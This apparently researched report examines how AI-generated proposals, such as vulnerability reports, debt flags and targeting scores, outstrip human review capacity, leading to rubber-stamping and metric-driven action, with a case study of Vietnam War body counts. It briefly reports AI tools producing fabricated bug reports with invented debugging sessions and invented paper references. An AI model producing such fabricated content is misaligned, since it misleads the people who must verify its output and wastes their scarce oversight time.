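# Throughput pressure: what organisations do when AI proposes more actions than people can check

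## Background: proposals, checking and action

Throughput pressure is the pressure to approve or act on proposed actions because there are many of them, they are waiting, and they are being counted. It can arise wherever one part of an organisation's work produces proposals and another has to check them, as in an air force that selects targets, a benefits agency that raises debts, a health insurer that refuses claims, or a team that maintains software. Clerks, soldiers and police officers worked under such pressure long before they had computers. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now draft far more proposals than the people responsible for them can examine.

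### From proposal to outcome

Work of this kind has four steps. First, a source, which may be an analyst, a member of the public or a program, proposes a candidate action, such as a strike, a debt notice or a claim denial, that still needs a decision. Someone then vets the candidate, which means checking it against evidence with the power to reject it. If it passes, the organisation acts. Finally, the action has an outcome, and the organisation may or may not learn whether it acted rightly.

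All four steps are visible in software security. The program curl, which moves data across the internet, has billions of installations, and outsiders regularly report suspected flaws in it. A maintainer, one of the developers who look after the code, works out whether the flaw exists and whether an attacker could use it. The developers then write and release a repair, and users find out whether it works. Most of the work is in the second step, checking the report. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the repair is usually quick once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw.

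The last step is easy to neglect. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that suggests a rush to repair flaws found by AI was breaking systems. The timing of the outages is not enough to establish which repair, if any, caused each one.

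Poor checking is also hard for an institution to notice. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that an institution responds to the errors it observes, and these are mainly the ones its reviewers catch. If 100 out of 1,000 candidates are wrong, careful reviewers might catch 80 and let 20 through, while hurried reviewers might catch 30 and let 70 through. When reviewers hurry, the count of known errors drops from 80 to 30, so the source looks more reliable.

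### When proposals cost almost nothing

The effort of making a proposal used to filter out some weak ideas. Someone who needed months to write a scientific manuscript had a reason to drop weak ideas early, and an editor could treat a careful manuscript as a modest sign of quality. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that science's filters depended on that effort, and that AI has reduced the effort of producing a paper far more than the effort of verifying one. Achim's economic model of peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) relies on the same mechanism, with easier production letting weaker researchers imitate stronger ones.

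Some evidence from outside the model supports this. Achim cites a study in which more sophisticated writing went with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with the help of language models, but a higher chance among those written unaided. An editor who still sorts AI-assisted manuscripts by their polish will therefore tend to favour the weaker ones.

Checking an AI's proposals can cost far more than generating them. Contrast Security, a company that sells security software, ran an AI scan over a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in fees and returned 3,560 findings. The company assumed that an engineer would need thirty minutes to review each finding. At that rate, the review would take 1,780 hours, most of a working year for one person, and the company estimated its cost at $128,000, excluding repairs. The company has an interest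 in making a rival method look expensive, and the thirty minutes is only an assumption. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about forty times as much as the scan.

The curl project's experience suggests that better proposals do not solve the problem. At first the maintainers received many confident but worthless reports, and on 1 February 2026 they stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. Later, reports returned in large numbers and were much better. Stenberg found that each of these took more time, presumably because a maintainer can dismiss obvious nonsense quickly but has to work through a plausible claim. Many described real bugs that posed no security risk, or repeated reports already sent in by others using the same tools.

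### What an organisation can do with the surplus

Vetting capacity is the number of candidates that the available people can check properly in a given time. An organisation that receives more than that has roughly five options, and most organisations combine them.

An organisation can let candidates wait in a queue. This keeps the standard of checking intact and does little harm when the candidates aren't urgent. Delay is more harmful for a software flaw, since attackers may find the flaw in the meantime, and Stenberg expects backlogs of this kind to grow.

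An organisation can discard some proposals unread or refuse to accept them. Naito gives the example of arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, which in 2026 limited each submitter to two papers a month. Such a rule protects reviewers' time but loses some good proposals along with the bad. The harm depends on the field, and ranges from the nuisance of a delayed manuscript to the possible disaster of an unread warning about a child in danger.

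The most obvious remedy, for organisations that can afford it, is to hire more people to do the checking. Bank of America took on 1,000 consultants to work through flaws found by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic (Kobie, 2026, *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws*). Few organisations could pay for that, and in some fields qualified people are scarce whatever the pay. In scientific publishing, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to figures from one large submission system that Achim cites. The number of acceptances probably held level or rose a little, because editors more than doubled the number of invitations over the period that the data cover. But submissions kept climbing. Elsevier received about 20% more in 2025 than in 2024, and Springer Nature over 30% more.

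Filtering by machine is the disputed option. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues that reviewers who refuse AI help are certain to lose, because human time stays fixed while the number of claims keeps rising. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) objects that repeated agreement between models is not independent evidence. A study of more than 350 language models supports this objection. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. A second model is therefore a weaker safeguard than an independent checker would be.

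The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* proposes that machines should run a paper's code and repeat its analysis with different random starting points, rather than imitate a reviewer's opinion. Unlike asking a model whether a claim sounds right, running the code checks the claim against something outside the models. Machine filtering is therefore best justified where a mechanical test exists, but many proposed actions depend on questions that have no such test, such as whether a man is a combatant or whether a patient needs another week of care.

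The last option is to check each candidate less. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that *k* times as many manuscripts leave each one with about 1/*k* of the reviewers' time. A manager has to choose and defend a queue, a refusal or a hiring round, but checking becomes less thorough without any such decision when conscientious people try to keep up. Naito observes that an overloaded institution rations review in any case, either openly under stated rules or silently through delay and declining scrutiny. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that a shortage of checking will not stop firms from deploying AI agents, because economic pressure will lead them to use the output unverified. This prediction comes from a model, and the main question for the cases and experiments is whether real organisations behave this way.

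### Wrong proposals, poor checks and incentives to act

After a bad outcome people tend to blame "the algorithm" or "human error", and either phrase can cover three different faults.

A wrong proposal is a fault in the source. Stenberg shows a report about curl that blamed a nonexistent function and backed the claim with a made-up debugging session and a crash that never happens. The usual measure of a source is its precision, the share of flagged candidates that are correct. Precision depends partly on the base rate, the share of true cases in the whole population searched.

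A poor check lets the wrong proposal through. In 2025, about one in twenty papers accepted at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, contained at least two references that software had probably invented, according to figures that Naito cites. The authors were at fault for including the false references, and the reviewers for missing them. One common cause of poor checks is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a sign that says the road is closed. When poor checks become routine, they turn into rubber-stamping, a formal review that almost never changes the outcome. For example, a manager might sign every expense claim without opening the receipts.

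A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the candidates were good. As a more direct test, Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisation slip known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

A reviewer or a unit has an incentive to act when approving a proposal brings more reward, or less trouble, than rejecting it. The incentive often comes from judging people or units by an output metric, a count of things done such as targets struck or cases closed. Gresham College's lecture *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial firm that tied its helpline agents' bonuses to the minutes they spent on each query. The agents soon hit the target fairly accurately, but the minutes did not measure whether the caller had received an answer.

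These faults need different remedies. A more accurate model will not make the manager open the receipts. Extra reviewers help little if their unit gains standing with every approval. A unit with no output metric may still approve bad candidates because its reviewers are tired. Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until reviewers approve by reflex.

### Measures that become targets

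Two observations from the 1970s explain why output metrics so often disappoint the people who introduce them. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the first in 1975, while writing about monetary policy. He observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...", wording he repeats in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2006). Most people know the idea in a shorter form, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it that form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

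Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when someone collected the data. In an office where every approved case needs an hour of careful work, the number of approvals is a fair guide to how much careful work the office does. If managers start to pay staff per approval, staff have a reason to skip the hour, and the number stops being a good guide. This can also happen with no change in pay, if software starts to prepare the cases and staff approve them with just a click.

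The American psychologist Donald Campbell made the second observation. The more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, Campbell argued, the more they will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police department solves. Under pressure to raise it, police and prosecutors damaged both the accuracy of the statistic and justice itself by offering lighter sentences to burglars who confessed to additional unsolved burglaries, some of which those burglars had probably not committed.

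Neither observation is a scientific law, because neither specifies how fast a measure decays or how much pressure starts the decay. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, and pointed out that some heavily used indicators, such as the American cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant to corruption. The use of an output metric is therefore a reason to look for distortion, but does not prove that distortion has occurred.

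### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show that a result follows from certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold, and Naito acknowledges that the paper's central constraint on review capacity is an uncalibrated hypothesis. Historical cases can show, sometimes in the participants' own words, that people in a real organisation responded to a count. But historians choose such cases because something went wrong, and units that kept the same count and behaved well leave less evidence.

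The best evidence about causes outside the laboratory comes from natural experiments, in which a rule or an external event changes the pressure on some people but not on comparable others. The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of the pressure, at least in that setting. Laboratory experiments allow tighter control and suit narrow questions, such as whether people accept a machine's wrong suggestion more readily when they are short of time. However, the volunteers seldom have a career or another person's life at stake. Usage data from deployed systems record real behaviour on a large scale but often lack a correct answer against which to judge each decision.

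Official inquiries can compel witnesses and obtain internal documents, so they provide good evidence of who knew what and who decided. Because they begin after a scandal, they provide little evidence of how common the fault is. Journalism and testimony cover places no inquiry has entered, especially secret military units, but they often rest on anonymous sources, and outsiders can rarely confirm the numbers. Records of actions, such as lists of strikes, can show how many there were and when, but seldom why anyone approved them. A trial of an institutional reform can show that the design worked where it was tried, but the organisations that volunteer may be the ones that needed it least.

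Evidence for one step in a chain does not automatically support the whole chain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies this caution to much larger catastrophes. An experiment can show that hurried reviewers approve more errors, but attributing a wrongful debt or a mistaken strike to hurried review also requires evidence that the reviewers in that organisation were hurried, that they approved the debt or strike because of it, and that a slower check would have stopped it.

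## Theory: why a surplus of proposals turns into pressure to act

### The limit on checking

Vetting capacity limits how many candidates reviewers can check properly. Naito writes the condition for checking them all as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of candidates that arrive in a period, L is the time needed to check one properly, and C is the reviewer time available in that period.

Suppose 12 reviewers each have six hours a day for checking. At half an hour per check, they can complete 144 checks a day. If a program starts to propose 1,000 candidates a day, giving each one half an hour would take 84 reviewers. The original 12 can get through all 1,000 only by spending a little over four minutes on each.

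*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory that helps to estimate how many more errors reviewers miss when they have less time. A reviewer who searches for *t* minutes finds an existing error with probability 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. With an illustrative κ of ten minutes, a half-hour check finds 95% of errors and a four-minute check finds about a third. The formula assumes that the reviewer searches steadily without knowing where errors are likely to be, so someone who knows the usual weak spots would do better in four minutes. But nobody will find an error that quickly if the decisive evidence is in another agency's files.

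The table shows the formula's results for the same 12 reviewers, assuming that one candidate in ten is wrong, that reviewers reject only the candidates in which they find an error, and that the organisation acts on all the others the same day.

| Candidates a day | Minutes per check | Errors found | Wrong actions a day | Share of actions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 30 | 95% | 1 | 0.6% |
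| 500 | 8.6 | 58% | 21 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 35% | 65 | 6.7% |
| 2,000 | 2.2 | 19% | 161 | 8.2% |

Wrong actions rise faster than candidates, because there are more errors to find and less time to find each one. Doubling the candidates from 500 to 1,000 triples the number of wrong actions.

The reviewers in this example are right to hurry if every candidate must have a decision by the evening. A quick look at all 1,000 candidates finds 35 of the 100 errors. If the reviewers instead gave 144 candidates a proper half hour each and approved the other 856 unread, they would find about 14. But if unchecked candidates can wait, reviewers who take the half hour act on about one wrong candidate a day. So most of the damage comes from the expectation that everything in the queue will get a decision.

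Real reviewers seem to respond to lost time in a similar way. Naito cites patent examiners, who search less and grant more when they have fewer hours for each application. Fatigue may add to the problem. In a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), sending more items to a reviewer who tires eventually lowered safety, but the rate of tiring was assumed rather than measured in people.

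Hiring more reviewers increases checking capacity, but growth in the number of candidates can soon use up the increase. Naito calculates that doubling a fixed staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years if the checking load grows by 30% a year. To keep up permanently, the staff would also have to grow by 30% a year. This argument assumes an open population of submitters who can multiply their output. Naito exempts a hospital whose fixed staff use AI to diagnose their existing patients, because the hospital controls its caseload.

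### What a looser threshold does to precision

In the table, the share of wrong candidates is constant, but when there is a surplus of candidates, often a larger share of them is wrong. A program that searches a population usually gives each person a score and flags everyone above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

If a program screens 100,000 people and 1,000 of them are true cases, the base rate is 1%. At a strict threshold, the program detects 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces 900 correct flags and 990 false ones, so its precision is 48%. At a looser threshold, it detects 97% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It then produces 970 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, and its precision drops to 16%.

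A manager who looks only at the detection rate sees it improve from 90% to 97%. But the looser threshold has added 4,030 flags, and only 70 of them are correct. Cases that should not be flagged outnumber true cases 99 to 1, so even a small rise in the false alarm rate produces thousands of extra flags.

The extra flags also leave less time for the old ones. Suppose the 12 reviewers have ten working days to clear the list. The strict threshold allows them about 23 minutes per flag, and the looser one about seven. With the same search formula and the same ten-minute average, reviewers miss about 100 false alarms under the strict threshold and about 2,400 under the looser one. Wrong actions therefore rise more than twentyfold when false alarms rise fivefold.

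A looser threshold can still be the right choice, even though it adds about 57 false alarms for each additional true case. The trade-off is worthwhile if a flag leads to a cheap second blood test and a missed case means an untreated cancer, but not if each flag leads straight to a debt notice.

### Why a source proposes too much

Whoever chooses the threshold may have good reasons to set it too low. Takáts (2006) analyses this problem for banks in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government so that investigators can look for money laundering. The title refers to the fable of the boy whose neighbours stopped listening after too many false alarms.

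In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction and receive a signal that it looks either suspicious or ordinary. The bank then decides whether to file a report, but the report cannot convey how strongly the bank suspects the transaction. The government investigates, putting more effort into reported transactions if reports carry information. It fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

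An ordinary-looking transaction might still turn out to be money laundering, so the bank compares the cost of reporting it with the expected fine for not reporting it. If the fine is $1 million and an unreported transaction has a one in 10,000 chance of leading to it, the expected fine is $100. The bank would not file a report that costs $150 in staff time, but it would file one that costs $5, even though nothing about the transaction looks wrong.

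With no fine, the bank saves its money and doesn't monitor transactions. A moderate fine makes it monitor transactions and report only the suspicious ones, which is what the government wants. A very high fine makes it report every transaction. Investigators then can't tell the suspicious ones from the ordinary ones, and they uncover no more laundering than they would with no reports.

A suitable fine exists only if reports are expensive enough. Let α be the share of transactions that are laundering, δ the probability that the bank's signal is right, *m* the cost of monitoring and *c* the cost of a report. Takáts shows that the good outcome requires

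m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

When 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, a fine can make the bank monitor transactions without making it report all of them only if monitoring costs at most about eight times as much as a report. If monitoring costs $20 and a report costs less than about $2.50, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything.

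This result applies directly to machine-made proposals, since software can make reports easier to produce without making it easier to find out the truth. Long before language models, Takáts warned that new technology would probably lower reporting costs and could start the flood. Takáts proposes smaller fines and a fee for each report. Banks otherwise ignore the fact that each weak report makes all the others less useful, and a fee would make them take it into account.

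The American record fits the model. Annual filings by banks and other depository institutions rose by an average of about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The agency that receives the reports complained that institutions were filing them "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". Takáts admits that the evidence is scattered, and prosecutors may have had other priorities after the attacks of 2001.

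In Italy, by contrast, inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to reports of low quality. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* by comparing how reporting changed at banks that inspectors visited and at banks they did not. The result could fit the model, in which pressure improves a lax bank's reporting before further pressure ruins it, because the Italian banks may have been in the first stage. But it means that a rising number of reports is not enough to show that a source has begun to cry wolf.

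### Counted decisions and uncounted care

A surplus of weak proposals does not by itself lead to action, because an overloaded reviewer could reject whatever there is no time to check. Explaining why reviewers would approve them instead requires identifying what they gain by approving.

Part of the answer comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which studies how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. In the simplest version of the model, the worker has limited attention, and spending it on one task is no more tiring than spending it on another. The worker is willing to put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks.

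Now suppose the employer adds a bonus for the task it can measure, which for a reviewer might be closing cases. A minute spent looking for contrary evidence is as tiring as a minute spent closing cases but earns no bonus, so the reviewer moves all of the effort to closing cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the work is worthless without the unmeasured task. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the measure is accurate and the worker does not mind risk.

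The complete shift of effort results from the strict assumptions. In the more general model, the effect depends on how the tasks interact. A bonus for one task draws effort away from the other if they compete for the same attention, but it can help both if careful work on one makes the other easier. For example, a fraud investigator who reads the file properly may also close the case sooner, because fewer people appeal. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume workers care only about pay and effort, which leaves out reviewers who would be ashamed to sign a file they hadn't read.

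The model does not include a surplus, but adding one makes the bonus much more harmful. If only 100 candidates arrive each day and the 12 reviewers have time for 144, a reviewer who skips a check gains nothing, because there is no other case to close. With 1,000 candidates waiting, the half hour that a proper check takes is enough to close about seven cases at the hurried pace, so a careful reviewer gives up the bonus on several other cases. Status, promotion or a supervisor's daily chart can have the same effect as a bonus if it depends on the number of cases closed.

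Rewarding accuracy instead becomes expensive when the AI is usually right. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows why. Suppose that a check costs the reviewer effort worth $5 and always finds any error, and that the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking changes the result one time in ten, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a hundred, the bonus must be at least $500, and a reviewer who checks nothing still collects it 99 times out of 100.

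Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules do not solve the problem, as long as pay depends only on whether the results are right. They build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who concluded that organisations may find it harder to motivate oversight as AI becomes more reliable, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. One solution is to pay reviewers for catching errors that the employer has planted. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however rare the AI's own mistakes become.

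Reviewers checking a low-precision source find many errors but have too many candidates to check. They have little reason to keep looking when precision is high, because each check is likely to find nothing.

Reviewers may also trust the source more than it deserves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes on a typical task, but dealing with the missed errors later takes longer than that, leaving a net loss of 33.5 minutes. These figures assume an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if it is missed. A manager who times the reviewers sees only the 12 minutes saved. Lijo found the same pattern in an experiment, but the reviewer was an AI model, so the result is weak evidence about people.

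### Unequal blame

Even without a bonus, a reviewer has to consider what will happen if they act on a wrong candidate or reject a right one. If the second mistake carries more personal risk, a cautious reviewer will approve.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this situation with a judge who must release or jail a defendant before trial. Suppose that jailing a harmless person counts as a loss of one unit and releasing someone who goes on to offend counts as a loss of four. The judge should release anyone whose risk of offending is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If an algorithm recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra penalty of five units for releasing someone against that advice who then offends, the cut-off drops to 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. The judge then jails defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% to avoid the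 extra penalty, even if the judge has seen everything the algorithm has and more.

Some evidence suggests that people do assign blame this way. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 56% when the description mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had flagged it. The radiologist made the same mistake in each version, but in the last one the radiologist had overruled a flag that was on record.

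This research suggests that the penalty isn't fixed. Participants were more lenient towards the radiologist when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. In a follow-up described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53% blamed one who had read it twice. Evidence of a real check gave some protection, but a reviewer with four minutes per case will find it hard to produce that evidence.

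The other half of the argument is that a person who follows a recommendation can share the blame if it turns out badly. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a change to bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see an algorithm's rating of each defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not set money bail for people rated low or moderate, but didn't change how the ratings were calculated. Albright compared cases just below the high-risk cut-off with cases just above it, before and after the change, and estimated that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in these borderline cases.

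Albright's explanation is that whoever designed the recommendation now shared the blame for a bad release. The data fit this explanation but don't rule out others, such as that judges took the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, provide more direct evidence that fear of blame matters. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. The rates at which defendants missed court or offended before trial changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have protected the judges more than the public.

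In Kentucky, the recommendation made judges more lenient. Unequal blame therefore creates pressure to follow the machine, and this becomes pressure to act only when the machine mostly recommends action. Systems that search for targets, fraud or unpaid debts usually do. They flag each person they suspect and produce nothing for the others, so a reviewer never gets a recommendation to leave someone alone. But a reviewer may fear blame for acting more than blame for waiting if the wrongly accused can sue or a newspaper is likely to publish their names.

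### When a larger pool helps

There is a good argument that a surplus of proposals should improve decisions. Imagine a clinic with 100 places on a treatment programme. If doctors refer 200 patients, the clinic has to take half of them to fill its places. If they refer 2,000, it can take the 5% who need treatment most, without approving any more patients. If need follows a bell curve, the average need of accepted patients rises from 0.8 to 2.1 standard deviations above the mean.

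The argument also works when people can check only a small part of the pool. A formal version by You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, has a cheap screen score *K* candidates, after which people examine the best *B* of them. The share of examined candidates that are worth the effort is roughly

p + c√(JK/B),

where *p* is the share in the whole pool, *J* measures how informative the screen is, and *c* is a constant of at most about 0.59. With the number of checks fixed, four times as many candidates double the second term. Even a poor screen can therefore make scarce checking time more productive.

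The gains shrink as the pool grows. If the clinic received 20,000 referrals, the average need of the accepted patients would rise only to 2.9 standard deviations, so the second tenfold increase adds less than the first. In You's analysis, the benefit grows only logarithmically with the size of the pool when checks are few and extremely high scores are rare, as they are on a bell curve. It grows much faster when a few candidates score far above the others. All of this assumes that the additional candidates are not duplicates, since ten reports of the same software flaw give a maintainer no more choice than one.

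The whole benefit of having more proposals comes from being more selective. If an organisation takes *A* actions from *N* candidates, the quality of its choices depends on the fraction *A*/*N*. When *A* stays at 100 and *N* grows from 200 to 2,000, the fraction falls from one half to one twentieth. If *A* also grows tenfold, to 1,000, the organisation still accepts half of the candidates, and its choices are on average no better than before.

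If the clinic was right to treat 100 patients at a given rate of error, it may be right to treat 1,000 at the same rate. But reviewer time is fixed, so checks get shorter as proposals increase, and the share of wrong actions rises, as it does down the last column of the table above. If the operator also loosened the threshold to get the additional candidates, a larger share of them was wrong before review.

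Between these extremes, an organisation can take somewhat more actions and still make fewer mistakes than before. Suppose it used to take 100 actions, of which 20 were wrong, and a pool of proposals ten times as large now lets it choose 100 of which only five are wrong. At that error rate, it would make 20 mistakes in 400 actions. It will reach 20 sooner than that, because each additional action comes from further down the ranking, where more of the proposals are wrong.

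The incentives described above all make it harder to limit the number of actions. A unit that earns credit for each action has a reason to take more when more are proposed. Unequal blame discourages selection, because a reviewer who picks the best 144 of 1,000 candidates leaves behind 856 flags, any of which could later become evidence of negligence. The saving from acting without a check may also grow, since *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that scarce experts and slow feedback will make checking more expensive, and for some tasks too expensive to be worthwhile.

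The remaining factor is whether anything other than the organisation's own choice limits the number of actions. A clinic has a fixed number of beds and a surgeon can perform only so many operations in a week, so a larger pool of proposals will often lead to better selection rather than many more actions. But a computer can print a debt notice or a claim denial for every name on a list, so the number of these actions will stay fixed only if someone sets a limit and keeps to it as the flags accumulate.

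## Case record: body counts and computer-scored hamlets in Vietnam

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people will neglect the parts of a job that their employer cannot count. The US Army gave many of its officers this incentive during the Vietnam War, when American forces fought communist insurgents, known as the Viet Cong, and regular North Vietnamese troops for control of South Vietnam. Army commanders judged many units by their body count, the number of enemy they reported killing. This output metric did not depend on a machine. Later in the war, Air Force planners used a computer's grades of rural settlements to help decide where to bomb, an early case of a machine's score feeding into decisions to strike.

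### Why the army counted the dead

In Normandy in 1944, Allied commanders could follow their progress on a map. Daddis (2009), in *No Sure Victory*, explains that this no longer worked in South Vietnam because there was no front line and many insurgents lived among the villagers. During Operation Attleboro in the autumn of 1966, 21 American and South Vietnamese battalions fought a Viet Cong division near the Cambodian border and reported 1,016 enemy casualties. The Viet Cong withdrew towards Cambodia and quietly came back after the Americans left.

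William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, could not invade North Vietnam and hoped instead to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. His intelligence chief said that "to obtain the attrition rate, enemy bodies had to be counted." According to Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, headquarters then added 28 (later 35) to every 100 known dead, to account for soldiers it assumed would die of their wounds or be permanently disabled. A battalion that invented 100 bodies could therefore add 135 to the official estimate of enemy losses.

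A metric can do harm even when everyone reports it honestly. Moïse gives an example from 1964, when American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched for weapons each month. The patrols moved to waters crowded with fishing boats, where they could search many quickly, and spent less time where they were more likely to find insurgents.

### How the count reached careers

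Officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months, according to *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017). In that time they could produce a body count, but they couldn't build up a district's government or win its people's trust. Moïse writes that an officer who reported low counts damaged his chances of promotion. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts a conversation Kinnard overheard in Vietnam, in which a colonel commanding a brigade said the Viet Cong were getting harder to find and a senior general replied that brigade commanders weren't getting harder to find.

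Commanders pressed their subordinates for body counts. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, led a battalion in Vietnam and recalled telling callers after a battle that he didn't know the body count. "Well, make one up," they replied. In a 1970 study of the army's professional standards, junior officers said they were given quotas and sent back to recount until they had enough bodies, according to *Vietnam War body count controversy*. An internal army review from the same year concluded that if commanders also tied rest periods, leave and medals to the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would be "practically irresistible".

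That review describes two different responses from an officer who is short of kills. He can make up a number, which corrupts the statistics, or he can have his men kill people who may not be enemies and count them. The two are hard to tell apart in the records because both raise the count of enemy dead without adding a captured weapon.

### Operation Speedy Express

The gap between bodies and weapons was especially wide in Operation Speedy Express. From December 1968 to May 1969, the army's 9th Infantry Division tried to drive the Viet Cong out of the northern Mekong Delta, part of a farming region of nearly six million people. The division claimed to have killed 10,899 enemy fighters while losing 267 Americans, and it captured 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Its reported kill ratio rose from 24 enemy dead per American in the first month to 134 in April, according to a book extract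 on Bookmate. The usual American ratio was about ten. The 9th reported a third of all the enemy dead claimed by the eight divisions the Pentagon was comparing at the time.

The historian Nick Turse reconstructed the operation for Type Investigations (2008) from army files and interviews. The central document is a letter that an anonymous sergeant in the division sent to Westmoreland in 1970. The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, but wrote that commanders were "riding us all the time to get a big body count". Soldiers shot anyone who ran. Helicopter crews hovered over farmers until they panicked and ran, then killed them. Units explained the missing weapons by reporting that bullets had destroyed them or that they had fallen into canals, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty.

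One episode in the letter shows how a commander could get around vetting without changing the rule, by misreporting the facts it relied on. An artillery observer refused to fire on a village because his map marked it as populated. The battalion commander swore at the company commander over the radio and falsely declared that the unit was in contact with the enemy so that the observer would fire.

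Louis Janowski, an American adviser in the Delta, wrote in 1970 that if 8% of the people in an area were Viet Cong, then about 8% of the people helicopter crews killed there were Viet Cong. By this rough estimate, the crews chose targets no more accurately than if they had picked people at random. This was one man's impression, though he had flown on the missions and had evacuated wounded children and old people.

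The Army's inspector general later estimated that Speedy Express had caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. The figure can only be approximate, because the units had reported the people they killed as enemies.

The division's commander, Julian Ewell, and his deputy, Ira Hunt, later attributed the numbers to better tactics, and Hunt said he found it "unbelievable" that soldiers would shoot innocent people to raise a count. Better tactics could explain a high kill ratio, but not why the division had, according to one of its own battalion commanders, the lowest ratio of weapons to kills in Vietnam. Fighting from the air accounts for part of the gap, since no one collects weapons when troops don't land. But another officer, Edwin Deagle, found that one of the ten battalions had captured 40% of the weapons the division captured. Either that battalion fought much better armed opponents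 than the other nine did, or the others were counting many unarmed people among their kills.

Two of the officers Turse interviewed had quarrelled with Ewell, and many witnesses spoke decades after the events, but their accounts agree with papers written at the time. Those papers include the internal review, which found the sergeant's account credible. Army investigators tentatively identified the sergeant in 1971, but Turse found no record that they contacted him, and senior officials closed the case that September. Ewell had left the division in April 1969, when the army promoted him to lead the largest American combat command in the world.

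### What the generals thought of the count

In 1974, Kinnard, by then a retired brigadier general and a professor of political science, sent a questionnaire to 173 generals who had held command in Vietnam. Jones, who taught at the US Army War College, reports that 64% completed it. Of these, 61% said body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army".

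Generals with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply thought the counts were sound, about two in five of the generals Kinnard asked thought they were often inflated. They had received the counts and passed them on, so they had little to gain from saying the counts were inflated.

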